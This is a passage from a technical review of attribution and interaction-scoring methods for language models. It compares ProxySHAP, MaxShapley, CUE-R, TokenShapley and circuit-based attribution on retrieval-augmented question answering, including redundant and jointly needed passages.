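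*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* examines how stable interactions are in multiple-choice questions after trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In its worked examples, 60% to 80% of the important interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even though the model gave the same answer. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

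Scores for larger groups were generally the least stable, which is a problem for methods that specialise in finding such groups. However, these were Möbius scores, and parity terms should be less sensitive to noise. SPEX's scores might therefore be more stable, but its HotpotQA and DROP experiments used one fixed prompt format per dataset, so they can't show whether this is true.

### More accurate scores from the same trees

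*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits trees to masked outputs but works from each tree's end points instead of parity terms. An input reaches a given end point only if certain sentences are present and certain others are absent, and a formula gives that end point's contribution to any Shapley or Banzhaf interaction. This is much faster for deep trees, because the number of parity terms can grow fourfold with each extra level.

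ProxySPEX is also biased because it explains the trees, which may not match the language model exactly. More accurate extraction can't remove this bias, but ProxySHAP can use the same model runs to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the result.

This correction is noisy. For groups of k sentences out of n, the bound on its variance is proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. With 100 sentences, nᵏ⁻¹ is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for groups of three. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 inputs or far more runs than nᵏ⁻¹, so the uncorrected trees are usually better for a long HotpotQA text.

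Across 54 datasets of tables, images, graphs and text, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX. When there were at most 25 inputs, Thies and colleagues compared the estimates with exact interactions, which they computed by trying every mask. This tests the interaction scores more directly than R² does, though the scores still describe behaviour on masked inputs.

The paper's main text doesn't mention any question-answering dataset, so it's unclear how much of the improvement carries over to reading comprehension. The same check would be feasible on short HotpotQA texts, because a text of 15 sentences has 32,768 masked versions, slightly more than the 31,488 runs SPEX uses for 100 sentences.

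## Joint evidence and yes/no answers in current language models

Many systems now search for relevant passages and add them to the prompt before a language model answers. People usually want to know which passages the answer came from, because they can check a passage themselves. Explanations of these answers therefore score passages instead of words, usually by removing one passage at a time, running the model again and measuring how much worse the answer gets.

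Exact calculation is easier with fewer units. Five passages have 32 possible subsets, so one could run the model on all of them, whereas SPEX needs thousands of runs to search for interactions among 100 sentences. But the number of subsets doubles with each extra passage, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are feasible only for a few documents. The paper also describes treating the documents as independent as unrealistic, because documents that answer the same question tend to overlap.

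### One score per passage

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, want search engines to be able to pay publishers according to what each source contributed. In their method, a language model splits the answer into key points and rates from 0 to 1 how well each passage supports each point. The value of a set S of passages is

v(S) = Σ wⱼ × (highest rating for key point j among the passages in S),

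where wⱼ is the weight of key point j. Each passage's score is its Shapley value under this function, which takes little computation. If two passages support the same point with ratings of 0.7 and 1, they share the first 0.7 equally and the better passage keeps the remaining 0.3. Their scores are 0.35 and 0.65.

One HotpotQA question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The key points are that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as chief of protocol of the United States. If one passage supports the first point and another supports the second, each passage gets 0.5, which seems a fair way to divide a payment.

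It is a worse guide to the model's behaviour. The formula also gives each passage a value of 0.5 by itself, although a reader with only one of them couldn't answer the question. If the model needs both, removing either one should remove the whole value, not half. The formula makes the interaction between two passages zero if they support different points and negative if they support the same one, but never positive. MaxShapley can therefore represent passages that repeat each other, but not passages that are useful only together.

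It also never removes anything from the model's input. If the model already knew about Temple's career from its training, the passages would get the same scores.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on questions with six passages each. They compared the top-scoring passages with those annotators had marked as relevant, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either. MaxShapley reached 0.88 on MuSiQue and used about 5% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required. On HotpotQA, it reached 0.83 in a check on 30 questions, while removing one passage at a time reached 0.52. Choosing two of six passages at random would average 0.24 if two are relevant. These results show that MaxShapley finds relevant passages well, but agreement with annotators tests only plausibility.

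The exact Shapley values are also an imperfect standard, because they depend on a language model that grades the answer to each subset of passages. In one case, the grader gave 0.3 to an answer that called Connie May Fowler a memoirist and 1.0 to an almost identical answer, and it gave the same grades in all ten runs. The second answer came from a prompt with one extra, irrelevant passage, so that passage would get credit for a gain of 0.7. An interaction combines four such grades, so one bad grade could easily create a large interaction where none exists. SPEX avoids this problem by using the probability of the original answer, but this requires access to the model's probabilities.

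### Removing two passages at once

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, gave Qwen3-8B five passages for each of 200 HotpotQA questions, and the model got 58.5% right. When they removed one passage, preferably one that the model said it had used and that came from an annotated article, accuracy fell to 28.5%. Adding a second copy of the passage instead left accuracy unchanged. Without any passages, the model got 22.0% right, so removing one passage eliminated most of the benefit of retrieval. Removing one passage also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on 100 questions from 69% to 48%.

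For 51 questions, the five passages included at least two with annotated evidence. Jain and Vedam removed each of the two separately and then both together. The F1 score fell by an average of 0.205 without the first, 0.186 without the second and 0.493 without either. In ten questions (19.6%), removing both lowered the score more than removing either one alone. In seven of those ten (13.7% of the 51), only removing both lowered it.

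They call this last pattern complementary, and conclude that single removals may understate a model's dependence on evidence when two passages are jointly necessary. But if the answer survives the loss of either passage, neither was necessary, and either one was enough. This is clearer with four idealised cases, in which the answer scores 1 with both passages A and B and 0 with neither:

| | Both needed | Either enough | Only A matters | Each adds half |
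|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop without A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drop without B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drop without both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excess over the worse single drop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When the model needs both passages, removing one has as much effect as removing both, so the excess is zero. The excess is also zero when only A matters, so the measure can't distinguish the two cases. A positive excess doesn't prove an interaction, because the excess is 0.5 when each passage independently adds half. Of the two percentages, only the 13.7% is clear evidence that passages interact, and the interaction is negative.

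The same runs are enough to tell the cases apart. The interaction equals the sum of the two single drops minus the joint drop. It is positive when both passages are needed and negative when either is enough, the same sign test used for the Iron Maiden question. For the published averages, the interaction is 0.205 + 0.186 − 0.493 = −0.102, so on average the passages in each pair were closer to substitutes than to two necessary steps.

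The averages also suggest that removing one passage usually accounted for most of the joint drop. The joint drop exceeded the larger single drop by an average of only 0.046, so the larger single drop averaged 0.493 − 0.046 = 0.447. The two single drops together averaged 0.391, so the smaller one averaged 0.391 − 0.447 = −0.056. Removing the less important passage must therefore sometimes have improved the answer. Questions on which each removal alone ruined the answer were either rare or offset by questions on which a removal helped. This would fit the shortcut on bridge questions, where a model ignores the passage that identifies the entity, or a model that remembers one of the two facts.

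In the paper's main example, the model has to name a book series, and the evidence is in the articles on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. Removing either article alone didn't change the model's answer, but removing both made it choose a different series. The model evidently didn't need both articles, although Jain and Vedam describe the question as requiring both and the annotators may have thought it did.

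The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for 13.7% runs from about 7% to 26%. The 51 questions may also include some that the model answered wrongly from the start, where no removal can lower the score. In the yes/no test, for example, Qwen3-8B wrongly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had different nationalities even with all five passages, and reported a confidence of 0.9. The probability of the model's own answer, correct or not, would be a better measure for explaining the model.

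One experiment supports using interactions to find interchangeable words, although its task was classifying short texts. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), researchers inserted invented words into the training data. One word determined a label alone, two others were interchangeable, and another two worked only together. The pairwise Shapley interaction index identified the type of word with an F1 score of 0.901, and HEDGE scored 0.889. The researchers consider this good support for detecting interchangeable words, but not the other two types.

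### Facts that appear in several places

Passages can be substitutes because they state the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that says 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and in another chart and sentence on page 34. Annotators marked only the first chart as the evidence. If a test hid this chart, the model would still give the same answer, and someone could wrongly conclude that it didn't use the document.

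In a sample of 154 questions about long documents, 19.5% had an exact copy of a necessary fact outside the marked evidence. A language model searched for the copies, and two human reviewers who checked a subset thought it had missed some, so the true share may be closer to a third.

To measure the effect, they gave four models six pages per question. Three models read images of the pages, and the fourth read the text. They first hid the marked evidence and then every known copy of the fact. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly with nothing hidden, and its last column covers facts that seemed to have no copy.

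| Model | Questions with a copy | Still correct, marked evidence hidden | Still correct, every copy hidden | No copy: still correct, evidence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct under the first mask but not the second. Hiding random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose them so that a copy was always present, but the effect is large in all four models. GPT-6.1's answers stayed correct at high rates partly because the fact was still somewhere on the pages in 14 of the 19 cases where it answered correctly without a known copy.

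Testing pairs can still miss redundancy when a fact appears more than twice. Two copies of a fact have an interaction of −1, like the two facts in the shortcut model. With four copies, removing any two changes nothing, so the interaction between any two in the full text is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. It becomes −1 only when the other two are also missing. The Shapley interaction index averages over texts with different numbers of copies and would give each pair −1/3. It therefore detects a dependence that small edits miss, although the heavily masked texts it uses can turn into nonsense.

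Per-unit scores computed from such texts do give credit to repeated facts, but they divide it among the copies. The researchers tried ContextCite, a 2024 method that resembles LIME. When a fact had copies, the marked block of text got about a third of the score it would otherwise have received, and all the copies together got about as much as a single block whose fact had no copy. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether a passage is unimportant or is one of several copies.

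One remedy is to find the copies by reading the document. The researchers had a model write down the fact in question, search for other places that state it, and check each one. Hiding everything it found lowered survival to 32–38% for the three smaller models, which closed 78% of the gap to hiding all the known copies. SPEX could in principle find the same groups from the model's outputs, without judging what the sentences mean, but it would need many more runs.

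Hiding every copy of a fact shows only that the answer depends on that fact. It can't show which copy the model used, because the results would be the same whichever one it was.

### Where does a "yes" come from?

Methods that trace the words of an answer back to the text can sometimes choose between copies, but they have trouble with yes/no questions. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores each context token with a vector that represents the words before it. For each answer token, it looks up the context tokens with the most similar preceding words. It then calculates each context token's Shapley value for a simple game, whose outcome is 1 if the nearest stored token matches the answer token and 0 otherwise.

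Only a context token identical to the answer token can get a positive score. That works when the answer is a name or number copied from the context. But if the answer to the Iron Maiden question is "no", neither "UK" nor "Australia" can get a positive score, while the "no" in an irrelevant phrase like "no longer" could. On a bridge question such as the one about the hockey arena, the seating capacity could get a positive score, but the arena's name could not. The scores also describe the lookup rather than the language model, which is never run on a changed text.

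Xiao and colleagues tested TokenShapley on five datasets, none of which focuses on two-step or yes/no questions. On QuoteSum, where annotators had linked key words in each answer to a source passage, TokenShapley found the right passage 91% to 93% of the time. A rival method that compares the model's internal vectors did so 76% to 84% of the time. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, TokenShapley's F1 score was 0.417, barely above ContextCite's 0.412. In the test closest to a behavioural one, the researchers removed the top-scoring sentences from news articles and measured how much less likely the model's summary became. In that test, TokenShapley did worse than ContextCite when ContextCite used 64 masked texts.

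Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, instead searched inside language models for the circuit, or set of components, that copies an answer from the context. They ran each model on a normal text and on a corrupted one about something else, then replaced the activity of selected components in the normal run with their activity from the corrupted run. Doing this for about ten attention heads reduced the answer's average probability to below 5%.

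In each model, one of these heads attended mostly to the answer's words in the context. The attribution method AttnAttrib uses only this head. For each token the model writes, the method selects the part of the context that the head attends to most, which requires no extra runs of the model. On HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B, its F1 score against the annotated evidence was 0.59 on the simplest questions and 0.43 on those with the most steps.

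On yes/no comparison questions, the model's F1 score was 0.14 when it had to answer with a single word and 0.48 when it also wrote supporting words from the context.

The low score is not surprising, because Basu and colleagues selected this head for helping to copy answers, and the word "no" usually isn't in the evidence to be copied. Earlier components probably make the comparison and pass on the result. Basu and colleagues looked for components that feed into the circuit but found no use for them in attribution.

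The result therefore shows a weakness in tracing copied words, not in per-token scores in general. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients measure how the input affects the output, so they can credit "UK" with contributing to a "no" answer. Each reached 72% accuracy in Ye and colleagues' yes/no test, although that figure isn't directly comparable with an F1 score against annotations, which measures plausibility. Basu and colleagues didn't test pairwise scores, so their study can't show whether those would have done better.

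The improvement to 0.48 should also be interpreted with caution, because the model's output had changed. If the model writes "No, Iron Maiden is from the UK and AC/DC is from Australia", the head can trace both countries to the right sentences. This helps a reader check the facts, but it doesn't explain why the model said "no". The shortcut model could write the same sentence and get the same attribution. To distinguish it from the comparing model, one would still have to remove each fact separately and then both together.
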